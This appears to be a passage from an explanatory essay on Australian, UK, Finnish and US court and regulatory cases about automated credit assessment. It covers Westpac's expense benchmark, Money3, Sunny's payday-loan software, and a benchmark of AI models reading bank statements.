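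Justice Murphy referred to the bank's "credit decisions systems" but did not say which steps software performed or whether a person looked at the application. In the three months before Harris's increase, the bank approved 71,800 applications from customers it had already assessed as eligible to apply. That volume suggests that much of the process was automated, though the agreed facts do not establish this.

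The judge traced the breaches to one employee's failure to report the conversation, and found no evidence of systemic failure. But he also wrote that the case pointed to "an absence of proper systems", because the bank's procedures made no formal provision for customers who disclosed a gambling problem. An employee who wanted to report such a disclosure might not have known how.

Both sides proposed a penalty of $150,000, and the judge accepted it. The maximum was $1.8 million for each breach, but he treated the breaches as a single course of conduct. The bank had also forgiven $24,090 of Harris's debt. Since July 2018 the law has barred lenders from sending invitations of this kind, so the same sequence of events is unlikely to happen again.

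The bank admitted everything, so the court heard no argument about how far the duty extends, and the case is a weaker precedent than a contested one. It is still useful for deciding what a company knows when a system makes its decisions. The bank accepted that it had to act on what a customer had told one employee, even though the information never reached the systems that decide on credit. An automated lender that lets customers speak to staff or type into a chat window therefore needs a way to get what they say into the credit decision.

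The bank had to look for signs of gambling because Harris had told it about his gambling. The case does not support a general duty to search customers' transactions for such signs, and ASIC did not suggest that the bank had to monitor Harris's spending outside the assessment.

### When the software gets it wrong

Neither case turned on software misreading a document. Three invented examples help to show how the same reasoning might apply.

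Suppose a program reads a forged payslip and accepts the salary on it. The payslip matches the income on the application form, but the same person produced both, and verification only works if the second source is independent of the first. If the lender also holds bank statements that don't show that salary, it has made the same mistake as Money3. If the forgery is good and the deposits match it, the lender has probably taken reasonable steps, because the duty does not require it to catch every fraud.

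The lender's knowledge of forgery also matters. The Federal Court of Australia contrasted Harris's case with an earlier one against another bank, ANZ, which had some knowledge that its checks were inadequate and that people could use fraudulent documents. Justice McElwaine's list of obvious failures included relying on "demonstrably unreliable material". A lender that keeps finding forged payslips but still accepts payslips without other evidence would be hard to defend, whether a person or a program reads them.

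A bank feed, which sends account data to the lender electronically, may leave out one of the borrower's accounts. The closest comparison in *Money3* is the $10,000 that Consumer 1 received before her statements began. The lender was not at fault, because nothing it had seen pointed to the payment. By the same reasoning, a lender is probably not at fault for missing an account if nothing it has seen points to that account.

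*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation study of US food benefits, makes a similar assumption when it counts errors as undetectable if the claimant did not report the information or withheld it. For bank accounts this is often too pessimistic, because people usually move money between their accounts and the transfers appear in the accounts the lender can see. If a borrower sends $400 a week to an unknown account and never seems to buy food, the lender has a reason to ask. A program that deletes every transfer before adding up the spending, as in the calculation for Consumer 2, would also delete this evidence. It should delete only transfers to accounts it can also see.

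The third example is a program that labels gambling as entertainment. This matters if the lender has a rule that refers frequent gamblers to a person, because the rule will never apply. It also matters if the lender assumes that borrowers can cut back on entertainment, because a problem gambler may be unable to cut back on gambling. It makes no difference to a check that only compares total spending with the declared amount.

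When illion's categories were wrong, Money3's analysts could fall back on the plain list of transactions. A fully automated lender has no such fallback unless it builds one. In Consumer 2's file, an illion summary listed her living expenses as $1,172.88 a month, less than half of what her main account showed, and nobody could explain how illion had arrived at the figure. The broker's form contained the same number, so a program that checked the form against the summary would have reported a match.

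Recent evidence suggests that AI models still make many errors of this kind. Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MortarBench*, tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask about mortgage applicants' bank statements. The researchers, from Columbia University and the company Tidalwave, created artificial statements using statistics from 300 real ones, and wrote 188 test cases. Some questions had a yes-or-no answer. Most asked the model to list particular transactions, such as unusually large deposits, and the researchers scored these lists with

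$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of transactions that the model listed correctly, $FP$ the number it listed wrongly and $FN$ the number it missed. A model that finds all three loan repayments in a statement but also lists two rent payments scores 6/8, or 75%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 80.8% overall. It did much better on yes-or-no questions (97.0%) than on lists of transactions (72.2%). The largest group of wrong answers on the lists, a third, came from misidentifying transactions, such as treating a personal loan as a buy-now-pay-later purchase. Models released since may do better. The test measured answers to individual questions rather than lending decisions, so the score does not mean that one loan in five would go wrong.

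The kind of error matters as much as the number. Gemini added at least one wrong transaction on 36.7% of the list questions but missed none. For a lender looking for hidden debts, this is the safer kind of error, since the lender can clear up a false alarm by asking a question. The researchers then had the model rate its confidence in each transaction and kept only those it was most certain about. This raised the overall score to 83.6%, but the model now missed at least one transaction on 3.3% of the list questions. A lender that tuned its system for the highest score would have accepted some missed debts in exchange for fewer false alarms, perhaps without noticing.

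Toles and colleagues also found that errors tended to repeat. After getting a question wrong for one set of documents, Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the same question wrong for another set as it was after a correct answer. Running the model twice and comparing the answers would therefore miss many mistakes. Some errors also affected some people more than others. When asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, the seven models picked out 74.0% of those from senders with non-English names and 15.7% of those from senders with English names. A lender that used such answers to decide whom to question would question some borrowers more because of who had sent them money.

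A lender can measure its own program's errors by having people label a sample of transactions and comparing the results. *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) describes this method for small and medium-sized businesses, with specialists labelling a random sample from additional firms to test whether the program worked beyond its original data. A random sample may contain too few gambling transactions to estimate how many the program misses. If one transaction in 200 is a bet, a sample of 1,000 will contain about five. The lender would learn more by sampling the transactions the program labelled as entertainment.

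Even this might not have caught Harris's gambling. He sometimes moved cash advances from his credit card to his ordinary account and gambled from there. A program checking the card statement could have correctly labelled those entries as cash advances and still found no gambling.

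## Assessment: statistical benchmarks or the borrower's own circumstances

A lender that has collected and checked a borrower's expenses still has to decide how to use them. Westpac, one of Australia's largest banks, assessed home loans with software that left customers' declared living expenses out of its main affordability calculation and used a statistical estimate instead. ASIC argued that this was not an assessment of the borrower. It lost a contested trial before Justice Perram (2019), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation (Liability Trial)*. It also lost a contested appeal before Justices Middleton, Gleeson and Lee (2020), in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Westpac Banking Corporation*, with Justice Middleton dissenting on the main point.

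### How Westpac's system decided

Between December 2011 and March 2015 the system conditionally approved the 261,987 home loans at issue, and nobody at the bank assessed any of them by hand. The borrower filled in a form listing income, debts and monthly spending, and a manager decided whether the application should go ahead. The software then applied more than 200 rules and either conditionally approved the loan, referred it to a credit officer, or declined it. After a conditional approval, the bank valued the property and verified the borrower's income.

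Some of the rules were simple, such as one for borrowers over 55 who would be past 75 when the loan ended. Another rule scored applicants using a statistical analysis of past loans. Justice Perram suppressed the details of some rules, partly because borrowers and brokers could have used them to manipulate the system. The case depended on two rules that he described in full.

The first, the serviceability rule, worked out what the borrower would have left each month:

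$$S = Y - (R + D + H + B)$$

Here $Y$ is income after a discount for caution, $R$ is the repayment on the new loan, and $D$ covers rent, child support and existing debts. $B$ is a buffer against higher interest rates. $H$ is the allowance for living expenses, which Westpac took from the Household Expenditure Measure (HEM), the usual Australian expense benchmark. The calculation did not use the amounts the borrower had declared for groceries, utilities, childcare, insurance and entertainment. If the result was negative and the borrower needed mortgage insurance, the system referred the application to a person. If the borrower did not need the insurance, the system referred the application only if the shortfall was more than $400 a month.

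The 70% rule did use the declared living expenses. It referred an application if those expenses exceeded 70% of the borrower's verified after-tax income. Westpac had long considered borrowers more likely to default if they spent more than half of their pre-tax income, and it chose 70% because the system used after-tax income.

### What the benchmark measures

Before 2010, Australian banks estimated living costs with a poverty index based on American data from the 1960s, adjusted for inflation. A group of risk managers from Westpac and other lenders wanted an Australian measure. The Melbourne Institute, an economic research centre, published the first Household Expenditure Measure (HEM) in May 2011.

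The institute took a national survey of spending on more than 600 goods and services and sorted them into three groups. Absolute basics include utilities and most food. Discretionary basics include restaurant meals, alcohol and domestic holidays. Non-basic items, such as jewellery and overseas travel, do not count. For each type of household the benchmark is

$$H = \text{median}(\text{absolute basics}) + \text{25th percentile}(\text{discretionary basics})$$

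Half of comparable households therefore spend more than the benchmark allows on absolute basics, and three-quarters spend more than it allows on discretionary basics. The benchmark varies with the household's location and number of adults and children. The institute also adjusted it for income, but Westpac's version omitted that adjustment, so a surgeon and a cleaner with similar families in the same city would have had the same allowance.

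The HEM allows for more than subsistence. Justice Perram was inclined to think that it covered a modest life with some participation in society, though he did not have to decide. The appeal judges noted that about 80% of the borrowers had declared spending below the benchmark. Using the benchmark made the calculation stricter for them. The practical dispute was about the other 20%, or roughly 52,000 loans, where the calculation assumed that borrowers would spend less than they had declared.

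### A worked example

Justice Perram imagined a borrower who takes home $4,000 a month and spends $1,600 of it: $1,200 on food, $200 on utilities and internet, and $200 on gym memberships. The new loan would cost $2,500 a month, which leaves the borrower $100 short:

$$4{,}000 - 1{,}600 - 2{,}500 = -100$$

His point was that this borrower can still repay, because cancelling the gym memberships more than covers the gap.

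He did not apply Westpac's rules to the example. The calculation here assumes a benchmark of $1,300 and no other debts, income discount or buffer. Under the serviceability rule, this leaves a surplus of $200. Declared expenses are 40% of income, so the 70% rule does not apply either. The second column below changes only the declared expenses.

| | Justice Perram's borrower | Borrower with higher expenses |
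| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| New repayment | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Declared living expenses | $1,600 | $2,700 |
| Surplus using declared expenses | −$100 | −$1,200 |
| Surplus using the $1,300 benchmark | $200 | $200 |
| Declared expenses as a share of income | 40% | 67.5% |
| Referred to a person under either rule | No | No |

The benchmark makes little difference for the first borrower, because even on the declared figures, a $100 shortfall is within the $400 tolerance unless the borrower needs mortgage insurance. The second borrower would have to cut spending by 44%. Neither rule detects this, because the 70% rule leaves out the new repayment and the serviceability rule leaves out declared living expenses.

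### From a rejected settlement to a test case

ASIC sued Westpac in March 2017, and the two sides then agreed on a $35 million penalty. Justice Perram rejected the deal in November 2018, according to Banking Day's *Appeal lands on ASIC Westpac lending beef*. Conventus Law (2019) reported that Westpac had admitted breaching its obligations, while Piper Alderman's *Westpac wins responsible lending case against ASIC* noted that the agreed facts did not disclose any breach. Both accounts can be right, and together they suggest a reason to reject the deal, since an admission is not much use if the facts behind it do not show what the bank did wrong.

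The trial went ahead in May 2019. ASIC (2019) said it had brought the case to test the responsible-lending provisions. The day before the trial, it abandoned its allegations that particular loans were unsuitable. It also accepted that lenders could use the HEM. It still claimed that a lender that did not take account of the borrower's own living expenses had not made the assessment the Act requires, and so had breached section 128 every time it lent.

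### Why ASIC lost

Justice Perram agreed with ASIC that the assessment has to be about the particular borrower and loan, and that the only purpose of the earlier inquiries is to inform it. But he did not accept that the lender must therefore use what it learns. A careful lender might ignore a borrower's dividend income as too unreliable, or refuse to count on savings. ASIC conceded that lenders need not use everything, so it had to explain why living expenses were different.

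The judge held that a lender must consider a fact only if the lender cannot do the assessment without it. Whether a borrower can repay without substantial hardship depends on the least that borrower could live on, and current spending does not show this. Someone who eats Wagyu beef every day with "the finest shiraz" can eat more cheaply to keep a home, and lawyers still call the ruling the Wagyu and shiraz case after this example.

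ASIC's claim also failed on the facts, because Westpac had used the declared expenses in the 70% rule. The judge treated that rule, which was designed to predict default, as also measuring ability to repay, though the dissent disputed this. He gave no weight to four earlier decisions that seemed to support ASIC. In three of them the lender had either not defended the case or agreed to the outcome, and in the fourth the parties had not argued this issue.

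His broadest statement was that a lender "may do what it wants in the assessment process", because sections 131 and 133 already penalise unsuitable loans. This reasoning relies heavily on regulators being able to prove that loans were unsuitable. ASIC failed to prove this for any of the five loans in *Money3*, even though it had the borrowers' bank statements.

The appeal judges did not go so far. Justice Gleeson read the remark as meaning that the lender chooses the method, provided that it has made the required inquiries and assesses whether the loan is unsuitable for the particular borrower. She also agreed with Justice Middleton that a defective assessment breaches section 128. Justice Perram had disagreed, partly because borrowers are entitled to a copy of their assessment, and if ASIC was right, 261,987 borrowers would have had no assessment to ask for. On the appeal judges' view, a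 system that estimated only a borrower's profitability, for example, would not be making the required assessment, and the lender would be in breach on every loan it approved that way.

Westpac's system passed this test. The serviceability rule used each borrower's own income, debts and proposed repayment, and a benchmark for that type of household, so Justice Gleeson did not accept that it ignored the individual. Under the 70% rule, every borrower also had at least 30% of their income left after declared living expenses, before rent and child support. ASIC suggested that a loan could pass both rules and still be unsuitable, but she called this speculation. The borrower with $2,700 of expenses shows that an application could pass with a large shortfall, but ASIC did not try to prove that any real customer was in that position.

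Justice Lee agreed with her and added that a law imposing fines should set out clearly what people must do. If a lender may ignore some of the information it has gathered, the Act doesn't specify which parts it must use. He also thought it sensible for a bank to rely on independent data such as the HEM.

### The dissent

Justice Middleton would have found Westpac in breach. He reasoned that an assessment is a prediction about one person, and that a sound prediction uses all the relevant information available. Westpac had chosen to compare income with expenses, so it had no reason "to turn a blind eye" to some of the expenses. The 70% rule did not fix the problem, because it only decided which applications went to a credit officer, and none of the loans in the case had gone to one.

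He accepted that the HEM was useful, and his alternative would have been simple to program. The lender compares the declared expenses, $E$, with the benchmark. If the declared figure is lower, it can use the benchmark to be cautious. If the declared figure is higher, it asks the borrower about the difference, or does some further analysis, before assuming that spending will fall. Until then, the allowance for living expenses is in effect

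$$L = \max(E, H)$$

Money3 had a similar rule on paper. Justice McElwaine quoted a 2017 guide that required its analysts to raise the company's standard allowance whenever an applicant disclosed a higher amount. If the standard allowance for phones was $30 a week and the applicant spent $50, the analyst had to add the extra $20.

The cost to Westpac of reviewing the roughly 52,000 loans above the benchmark would probably have been modest. If a credit officer had spent 15 minutes on each, the work would have taken about 13,000 hours over a little more than three years, which is two or three full-time staff. The 15 minutes is an assumption, and some cases would have taken much longer, but Westpac could have reviewed these loans without giving up automation or reading every file.

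The dissent is hard to fault as lending practice but less convincing as a reading of the statute, because section 129 does not tell a lender to compare declared expenses with anything. Justice Middleton replied that a lender keeps a great deal of flexibility as long as it considers the actual borrower. That principle is workable, but it does not fully answer Justice Lee's question about how a lender would know which facts it could safely leave out.

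### Can the borrower spend less?

The judges disagreed most sharply about whether a lender can assume that borrowers will cut back. Justice Lee thought it "plain" that borrowers can be expected to give up some things to meet their repayments. This is often true of home buyers, who may be planning to do so. But ASIC pointed to expenses that some people cannot reduce, such as medical bills, school fees and support for elderly parents. Justice Middleton added that some people would not give up even luxuries such as Wagyu beef.

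Justice Perram was right that the total of a borrower's expenses does not by itself show which ones they could do without. But the lender still has reason to consider the total, since the obvious way to find out what a borrower could cut is to look at what they spend and ask. The same objection applies to the benchmark, because a median household's spending shows no more about the least this borrower could live on.

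The size of the cut also matters, because the test under the Act is what is likely, and a borrower is much more likely to manage a 6% reduction, as in Justice Perram's example, than a 44% one. A declared figure slightly above the benchmark is weak evidence of hardship, but one that is twice the benchmark is a good reason to ask questions.

ASIC could have made this argument under section 130 by alleging that Westpac should have asked borrowers with high expenses what they could give up. Justice Perram pointed out that ASIC had not done so, and said he was not deciding the point.

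### Interest-only loans

ASIC had a separate complaint about 154,351 of the loans, which began with a period when the borrower paid only interest. Afterwards the borrower has to repay the whole principal in the time that remains, so the repayments are higher than on an ordinary loan. The monthly repayment on a loan of $P$ over $n$ months at a monthly interest rate $i$ is

$$R = \frac{P\,i}{1 - (1+i)^{-n}}$$

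On a hypothetical 30-year loan of $500,000 at 6% a year, interest-only for the first ten years, the borrower pays $2,500 a month during those years and about $3,582 a month for the next twenty. Westpac's method ignored the interest-only period and spread the principal over all 30 years, which gives about $2,998 a month. On one real loan, the bank used $6,267 a month in its calculation, although its offer document said the borrower would eventually owe $7,709 a month.

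ASIC argued that Westpac had assessed a different loan from the one proposed, but all four judges disagreed. Justice Perram observed that using the later repayments would also be wrong for the early years. Although Justice Middleton insisted on looking at the actual borrower, he accepted Westpac's figure. He regarded it as a legitimate choice of method because the bank had derived it from the terms of the proposed loan and used it to estimate repayments over the full term.

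The point about the early years is correct but does not help much with affordability, because a borrower who can manage $3,582 can also manage $2,500, but the reverse is not true. The judges held only that using Westpac's figure did not mean the bank had failed to make an assessment. They did not say it was the best figure. A lender could still breach the ban on unsuitable loans if the borrower clearly would not be able to afford the later repayments.

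### What the ruling does not protect

*ASIC v Westpac* is a narrower authority than its reputation suggests. ASIC did not allege that any of the loans was unsuitable, or challenge the bank's inquiries or verification. The court did not decide whether the HEM was a good measure of hardship, because ASIC's argument did not depend on the answer. It also did not decide how well Westpac's credit officers handled the loans that the system referred to them, because the case covered only loans that were not referred.

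Money3 still tried to rely on the ruling, arguing that a lender with no duty to consider all of a borrower's expenses had no duty to look for them in bank statements. Justice McElwaine disagreed. *Westpac* was about an automated system applying fixed rules to a very large number of loans, with no evidence about any particular borrower. In this case, he had to decide what a reasonable lender would have asked and checked for each of six people.

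He still followed the appeal judges on how freely a lender can use what it learns. The legal difference between the cases is therefore what ASIC attacked, not the use of software. ASIC attacked Westpac's assessment, but it attacked Money3's inquiries and checks as well. *Westpac* would probably help an automated lender accused of failing to check expenses no more than it helped Money3.

Together, the two rulings mean that a lender may have to verify a figure that it can then leave out of its calculation. But leaving it out is risky, because a verified figure that shows likely hardship still counts when a court decides whether the loan was unsuitable. A lender that uses a benchmark is safest comparing it with the borrower's verified expenses and referring the application if those expenses are much higher.

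ASIC's guidance has kept to a similar position. Hunt & Hunt's *Responsible Lending guidance in turmoil following decision by the Federal Court* noted that the trial ruling came only days before ASIC was due to consult on revising Regulatory Guide 209. ASIC issued the revised guide in December 2019, before the appeal. It lets lenders use a benchmark to test whether declared expenses are plausible, but not as a substitute for asking about them. After losing the appeal, ASIC (2020) said it would consider whether lenders needed further measures or clarification. Justice Perram had already held that ASIC's advice could not affect what the Act means.

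After the trial, the advocacy group Consumer Action Law Centre argued in *Time to implement Hayne recommended law reform following court decision* that the government now had to legislate. Kenneth Hayne, the former High Court judge who led the royal commission into Australian banking, had decided not to recommend changing these laws while the case was under way. But he had said Parliament should quickly fill any gap that the courts revealed in the duties to inquire and verify. His words do not quite fit the result, because the gap was in the duty to assess.

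### Estimates in Finland and the United States

A Finnish tribunal took a stricter view of statistical assessment, though under discrimination law. In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a man buying building materials online. He was a Finnish speaker in his thirties from a thinly populated rural area. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reported that he would have passed had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker. *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, dates the tribunal's decision, number 216/2017, to 21 March 2018.

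The company had used a statistical score based on gender, age, language and place of residence without assessing the man's own finances, according to *Algorithms in credit scoring*, a summary from Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The tribunal held that this was direct multiple discrimination. It prohibited the practice and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company disobeyed. The Finnish news service MTV Uutiset reported that the company had six months to comply.

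In both cases, software used facts about groups of people. Westpac used them to estimate only one part of the calculation, and took the borrower's income, debts and repayments from the application. Svea Ekonomi used group averages instead of looking at the applicant's finances. The Finnish tribunal also objected to the characteristics in Svea Ekonomi's score, because the method was based essentially on grounds that the law prohibits. Its ruling therefore does not ban statistical estimates in general. In a review published in April 2026, Finland's financial supervisor found that some lenders still had not checked whether their scoring criteria complied with equality law (FIN-FSA, 2026).

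In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sued Vanderbilt Mortgage, which finances factory-built homes, under the federal rule on mortgage borrowers' ability to repay. Among other things, the bureau alleged that Vanderbilt had approved loans using unrealistically low estimates of living costs. It dropped the case the following month, before any court had ruled on the allegations.

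The bureau's argument avoids ASIC's main difficulty, because a regulator that argues an estimate is too low does not have to show that the law requires lenders to use each borrower's own figures. It does need evidence of what borrowers really spend. Lenders often have some already, because they can compare their estimates with the expenses borrowers declare on application forms. Westpac would have found from its forms that one borrower in five declared expenses above the benchmark.

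## Suitability for the borrower and risk to the lender

An expense benchmark at least estimates part of the borrower's budget, but many lending models predict only whether the lender will get its money back. That prediction is often a fair guide to affordability, because people who run out of money tend to miss payments. But it fails when a borrower keeps paying by going without necessities or borrowing more.

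The Australian Act's unsuitability test expressly includes borrowers who could repay only with substantial hardship. The Act does not define "substantial hardship", but Justice Gleeson said in the Westpac appeal that it means more than mere hardship, and quoted an earlier judge's description of hardship as any condition that "presses with particular asperity" on a person.

### How a model is trained on repayment

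The training data for a scoring model record an outcome for each past loan. The set-up in Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026), in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, is typical: the outcome $y$ is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if the borrower defaulted. The model turns the facts $x$ about an applicant into a score $h(x)$, its predicted probability of repayment. To fit the model, a computer usually adjusts the weights until they make this sum over all past loans as small as possible:

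$$-\sum_i \left[\, y_i \ln h(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-h(x_i)) \,\right]$$

Training minimises the sum of the model's prediction errors. A repaid loan adds 0.11 to this sum if the model gave it a 90% chance of repayment and 0.69 if the model gave it 50%, regardless of where the borrower found the money. Someone who repaid from wages and someone who sold their furniture to repay both count as 1, so training raises the scores of future applicants who resemble either of them.

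Suppose a borrower takes home $3,000 a month, pays $1,400 in rent and $1,000 for other essentials, and takes out a three-year loan with repayments of $700:

$$3{,}000 - (1{,}400 + 1{,}000 + 700) = -100$$

The borrower puts the missing $100 on a credit card each month. If the card charges 2% a month and the borrower cannot pay any of it off, the card debt after $n$ months is

$$D_n = 100 \times \frac{1.02^n - 1}{0.02}$$

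| Months since the loan began | Payments missed on the loan | Owed on the card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 0 | $1,341 |
| 24 | 0 | $3,042 |
| 36 | 0 | $5,199 |

A real card would require a minimum payment, which this borrower would also have to borrow. By the end, interest on the card comes to about $104 a month, more than the original shortfall. But the first lender has recorded 36 on-time payments, so the loan will count as a success in the training data for its next model. If the borrower later defaults on the card, that default goes into another company's training data.

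The lender also doesn't know how the people it turned away would have fared with a loan. Fang and colleagues point out that lending decisions affect the data available for later models. A lender that selects people likely to pay on time therefore collects more data on borrowers who do, including those who are struggling financially but still pay on time.

Even research concerned with borrowers' interests often uses the same outcome. Fang and colleagues measured how much rejected applicants would have to change to win approval. Using mortgage data, they found that rejected women would have to change more than rejected men, even when the model passed standard fairness tests. Their method reduced the gap by more than half with modest changes to the model's predictions. It could make access to credit fairer, but it would still count the borrower with the growing card debt as a success.

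### The disagreement in Westpac

The judges in the Westpac case disagreed about whether the 70% rule, which Westpac had designed to predict default, could also help answer the legal question. Justice Perram held that it could.

Both sides could find support in the Explanatory Memorandum to the Act. It described the legal standard as objective and separate from a lender's policies, which change with the lender's appetite for risk, so a borrower who met those policies would not necessarily meet the legal standard. But it also said the inquiries and assessments for both purposes would be "very similar" in most cases, and Justice Perram relied on that remark.

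Justice Middleton, dissenting, held that the Act had added new requirements to the credit-risk check that prudent lenders had always made. A lender could decide that the risk of default was acceptable to it without considering whether the loan was unsuitable for the borrower. A rule about default might also measure ability to repay, but a court had to check whether it did. In his view the 70% rule did not measure this, because it ignored the repayments on the proposed loan.

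Justice Gleeson, in the majority, took a position between the two. She called being outside the high-risk group a "positive although not conclusive indicator" of a borrower's ability to repay. She accepted that the 70% rule did not evaluate the particular loan, but held that it contributed to an assessment that also included the serviceability calculation.

Justice Middleton was more persuasive on what a default rule measures. Low default risk is reasonable evidence that a borrower will comply with the contract, but much weaker evidence about the hardship involved in complying. Westpac's own statistical expert, an actuary, gave evidence about late payments. On appeal, the majority allowed Westpac to use a default rule alongside a calculation of the borrower's surplus, and did not decide that a default score would be enough by itself. This supports a narrower reading than that of the law firm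 Hunt & Hunt, which thought the trial ruling had shifted the emphasis back towards the lender's concerns. A lender that approved loans on a score alone would therefore get limited help from the case.

### Affordability in the UK rules

UK regulators drew this distinction explicitly. The Office of Fair Trading, which then licensed lenders, called affordability a "borrower-focused test" and creditworthiness a "creditor-focused test" in its 2010 guidance. The FCA took over in April 2014, and its first rules required lenders to consider both whether the customer could make the repayments and whether the loan could damage the customer's financial situation. The accompanying guidance defined sustainable repayments as ones the customer could make on time while meeting other reasonable commitments, and without borrowing to do so. The borrower with the $100 shortfall could not meet that definition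 even in the first month.

In 2018 the FCA rewrote the rules to name credit risk and affordability separately. It said it did not expect lenders to assess both equally well, because they have a strong commercial reason to predict default but less reason to investigate wider harm to customers who will still be profitable.

Wonga, then Britain's best-known payday lender, used software on its website to approve small loans within minutes. In 2014 the FCA asked for figures on its repeat lending to customers, and concluded that it was not taking adequate steps to check whether they could repay sustainably. Under an agreement announced that October, Wonga wrote off the debts of about 330,000 customers who were more than 30 days behind. Another 45,000 or so, who were less far behind, had to repay their loans without interest or charges. Wonga also agreed to tighten its lending criteria.

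This outcome was negotiated, so no court examined the software. The relief went to people in arrears, so a customer who had repaid Wonga by borrowing from a competitor got nothing from the write-off, although the FCA's concern about repeat lending applied to that customer too.

### Kerrigan: 51 loans from one lender

A court examined this kind of software in detail six years later, when Judge Worster (2020) decided *Kerrigan and ors v Elevate*, a contested case about Sunny, an online lender owned by Elevate Credit International. The twelve claimants came from a group of 350, according to the Law Gazette. Sunny offered loans of £100 to £950 for up to six months and promised the money within 15 minutes of approval. One advertised version charged 24% interest a month. The software usually decided applications in five to ten seconds.

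The software had three parts:

- The affordability check set a maximum loan. Until September 2014 it simply refused loans above 70% of the customer's declared monthly income. Later it took the customer's disposable income, $M$, reduced it by 20% for caution, and calculated a limit of $50 \times 0.8M / m$, rounded down to the nearest £50, where $m$ depended on the interest rate. A customer with £250 to spare and a multiplier of 20.13 could borrow £450.
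- The creditworthiness check applied yes-or-no rules about matters such as age, arrears and the number of short-term loans still open.
- The commercial risk score, used for a customer's first loan, predicted repayment from 12 facts in one version and 98 in a later one.

The affordability check ran last and had little effect, because applications that passed the other two parts would pass it too. The risk score gave applicants more points for having closed more credit accounts and for having obtained credit more often. Both are sensible predictors of repayment, but they are also typical of someone who keeps taking out short-term loans.

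Ms Kerrigan took out 51 Sunny loans in 25 months. When she took out the fiftieth, she had taken 119 loans from all lenders in the previous year. Another claimant, Mr Hiscox, took out 54 Sunny loans in just under three years. Sunny had a rule limiting existing customers to three open short-term loans, later four. But the rule relied on data from credit reference agencies, which put Sunny's own loans in a different category until 2017, so for most of the period the rule did not count them.

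The clearest example of the difference between credit risk and affordability is Christopher Kuschel, a primary school teacher. He repaid his first 21 Sunny loans early and fell into arrears only on his last, so on Sunny's data he was an excellent customer until almost the end. But his finances deteriorated during those two years, and he had taken out 112 high-cost loans in under four years. In November 2017 he entered an individual voluntary arrangement, a formal deal with creditors for people who cannot pay their debts.

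His case also shows how little some lenders can find out. Much of the borrowing paid for alcohol, drugs and expensive websites. Judge Worster held that Sunny could not reasonably have discovered this, although it could have discovered the pattern of loans.

The judge also explained why customers could repay on time even as their financial difficulties grew. They still needed to borrow and knew that a default would stop them borrowing from that lender again, so they kept up their repayments, sometimes with money from another lender.

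He found that Sunny had breached the FCA's rules by never considering whether repeat borrowing was harming the customer. He did not require it to buy more data from credit agencies, partly because the loans were small and the agencies' records had known gaps. But Sunny already had accurate records of its own loans, which it could use at no extra cost, and it gave no reason for leaving them out of the creditworthiness check. As in *Money3*, the lender lost over information it already held, but here the omission was built into the software that made the decisions.

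For a similar reason, Sunny's rules ignored county court judgments (court orders to pay a debt) until relatively recently. Its director of data science testified that a judgment did not necessarily predict a "poor customer outcome", since it might concern something as small as a parking ticket. Judge Worster answered that inability to pay even a small sum was a classic sign of hardship. Both could be right, because a fact can reveal a lot about a borrower's finances but do little to help predict whether they will repay £200.

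The claimants argued that no loan should have gone ahead without an adequate system, but the judge held that each borrower had to prove a loss caused by the breach to recover damages. Some loans might have helped with a short-term crisis. If Sunny had refused, the claimants would probably have applied to another lender, which might have approved them lawfully because it did not know about the Sunny loans. Damages would have to reflect that chance. Sunny went into administration before judgment, and the judge did not calculate anyone's loss. The claimants also argued that their relationship with Sunny was unfair under the Consumer Credit Act. Gough Square's *Causation in the context of unaffordable payday loans* (2020) explains that the court applies a different test of causation to that claim.

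The Financial Ombudsman Service, the UK's free complaints body for financial customers, considered the case of Mr C, who took out 26 loans from Sunny in about 15 months. It provisionally concluded that Sunny should not have made loans 9 to 26, because by the ninth the pattern suggested that his borrowing was unsustainable.

Australian law once contained a fixed version of this test. The Act, as it stood in 2013, presumed substantial hardship if someone seeking a "small amount credit contract", the category that includes payday loans, had held two or more other such loans in the previous 90 days. The presumption applied even if the borrower had repaid them all, although the lender could rebut it. A program can apply such a rule by counting loans, without estimating the risk of default.

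### When a lender can profit from default

How much default a lender can tolerate depends on what it charges. In one of Sunny's advertised examples, a customer borrowed £400 and repaid £752.24 over six months, which gave the lender £352.24 in interest. If a defaulting customer repaid nothing, the lender would break even, before its other costs, at a default rate of

$$\frac{352.24}{352.24 + 400} \approx 47\%$$

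Sunny's customers usually repaid early, which reduced the interest, and a real lender must also pay for staff and funding. Even so, the calculation shows why acceptable credit risk is not a stable measure of affordability. A higher interest rate makes more applicants acceptable to the lender but also makes the loan harder for each of them to repay.

In January 2023, New York's attorney general and the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau made a more serious allegation in a lawsuit against Credit Acceptance, a Michigan company that finances used cars for people with poor credit (Mother Jones, *New York Teams Up With the Feds to Sue Subprime Auto King*, 2023). According to the complaint, the company's scoring model predicted how much the company would eventually collect, including the proceeds of repossessing the car and suing for the rest of the debt, rather than whether the borrower could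 repay.

In a hypothetical example, one borrower pays $9,000 in instalments. Another pays $3,000 and then defaults, after which the lender sells the car for $4,000 and recovers $2,000 through the courts. A model that predicts total collections gives both loans the same value, whereas a model that predicts default would at least distinguish them. If each loan cost the lender $7,000 to acquire, both look profitable, though the second borrower has lost the car and been sued.

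The CFPB and the New York attorney general said that nearly 90% of Credit Acceptance's New York borrowers fell behind at some point and that more than half failed to repay, according to Auto Remarketing's *Credit Acceptance responds to suit by CFPB & NY AG*. They also said that contracts stating an annual rate of 22.99% or 23.99% actually cost more than 38% on average. The attorney general said that nearly half of the cars financed in the state were repossessed, amNewYork reported. PYMNTS's *CFPB and NY Attorney General Sue Auto Lender Credit Acceptance* quotes the CFPB's director as saying that these were loans the company's "own systems predicted the borrowers can't afford to repay". The company told PYMNTS that it had complied with the law and that the complaint had no merit.

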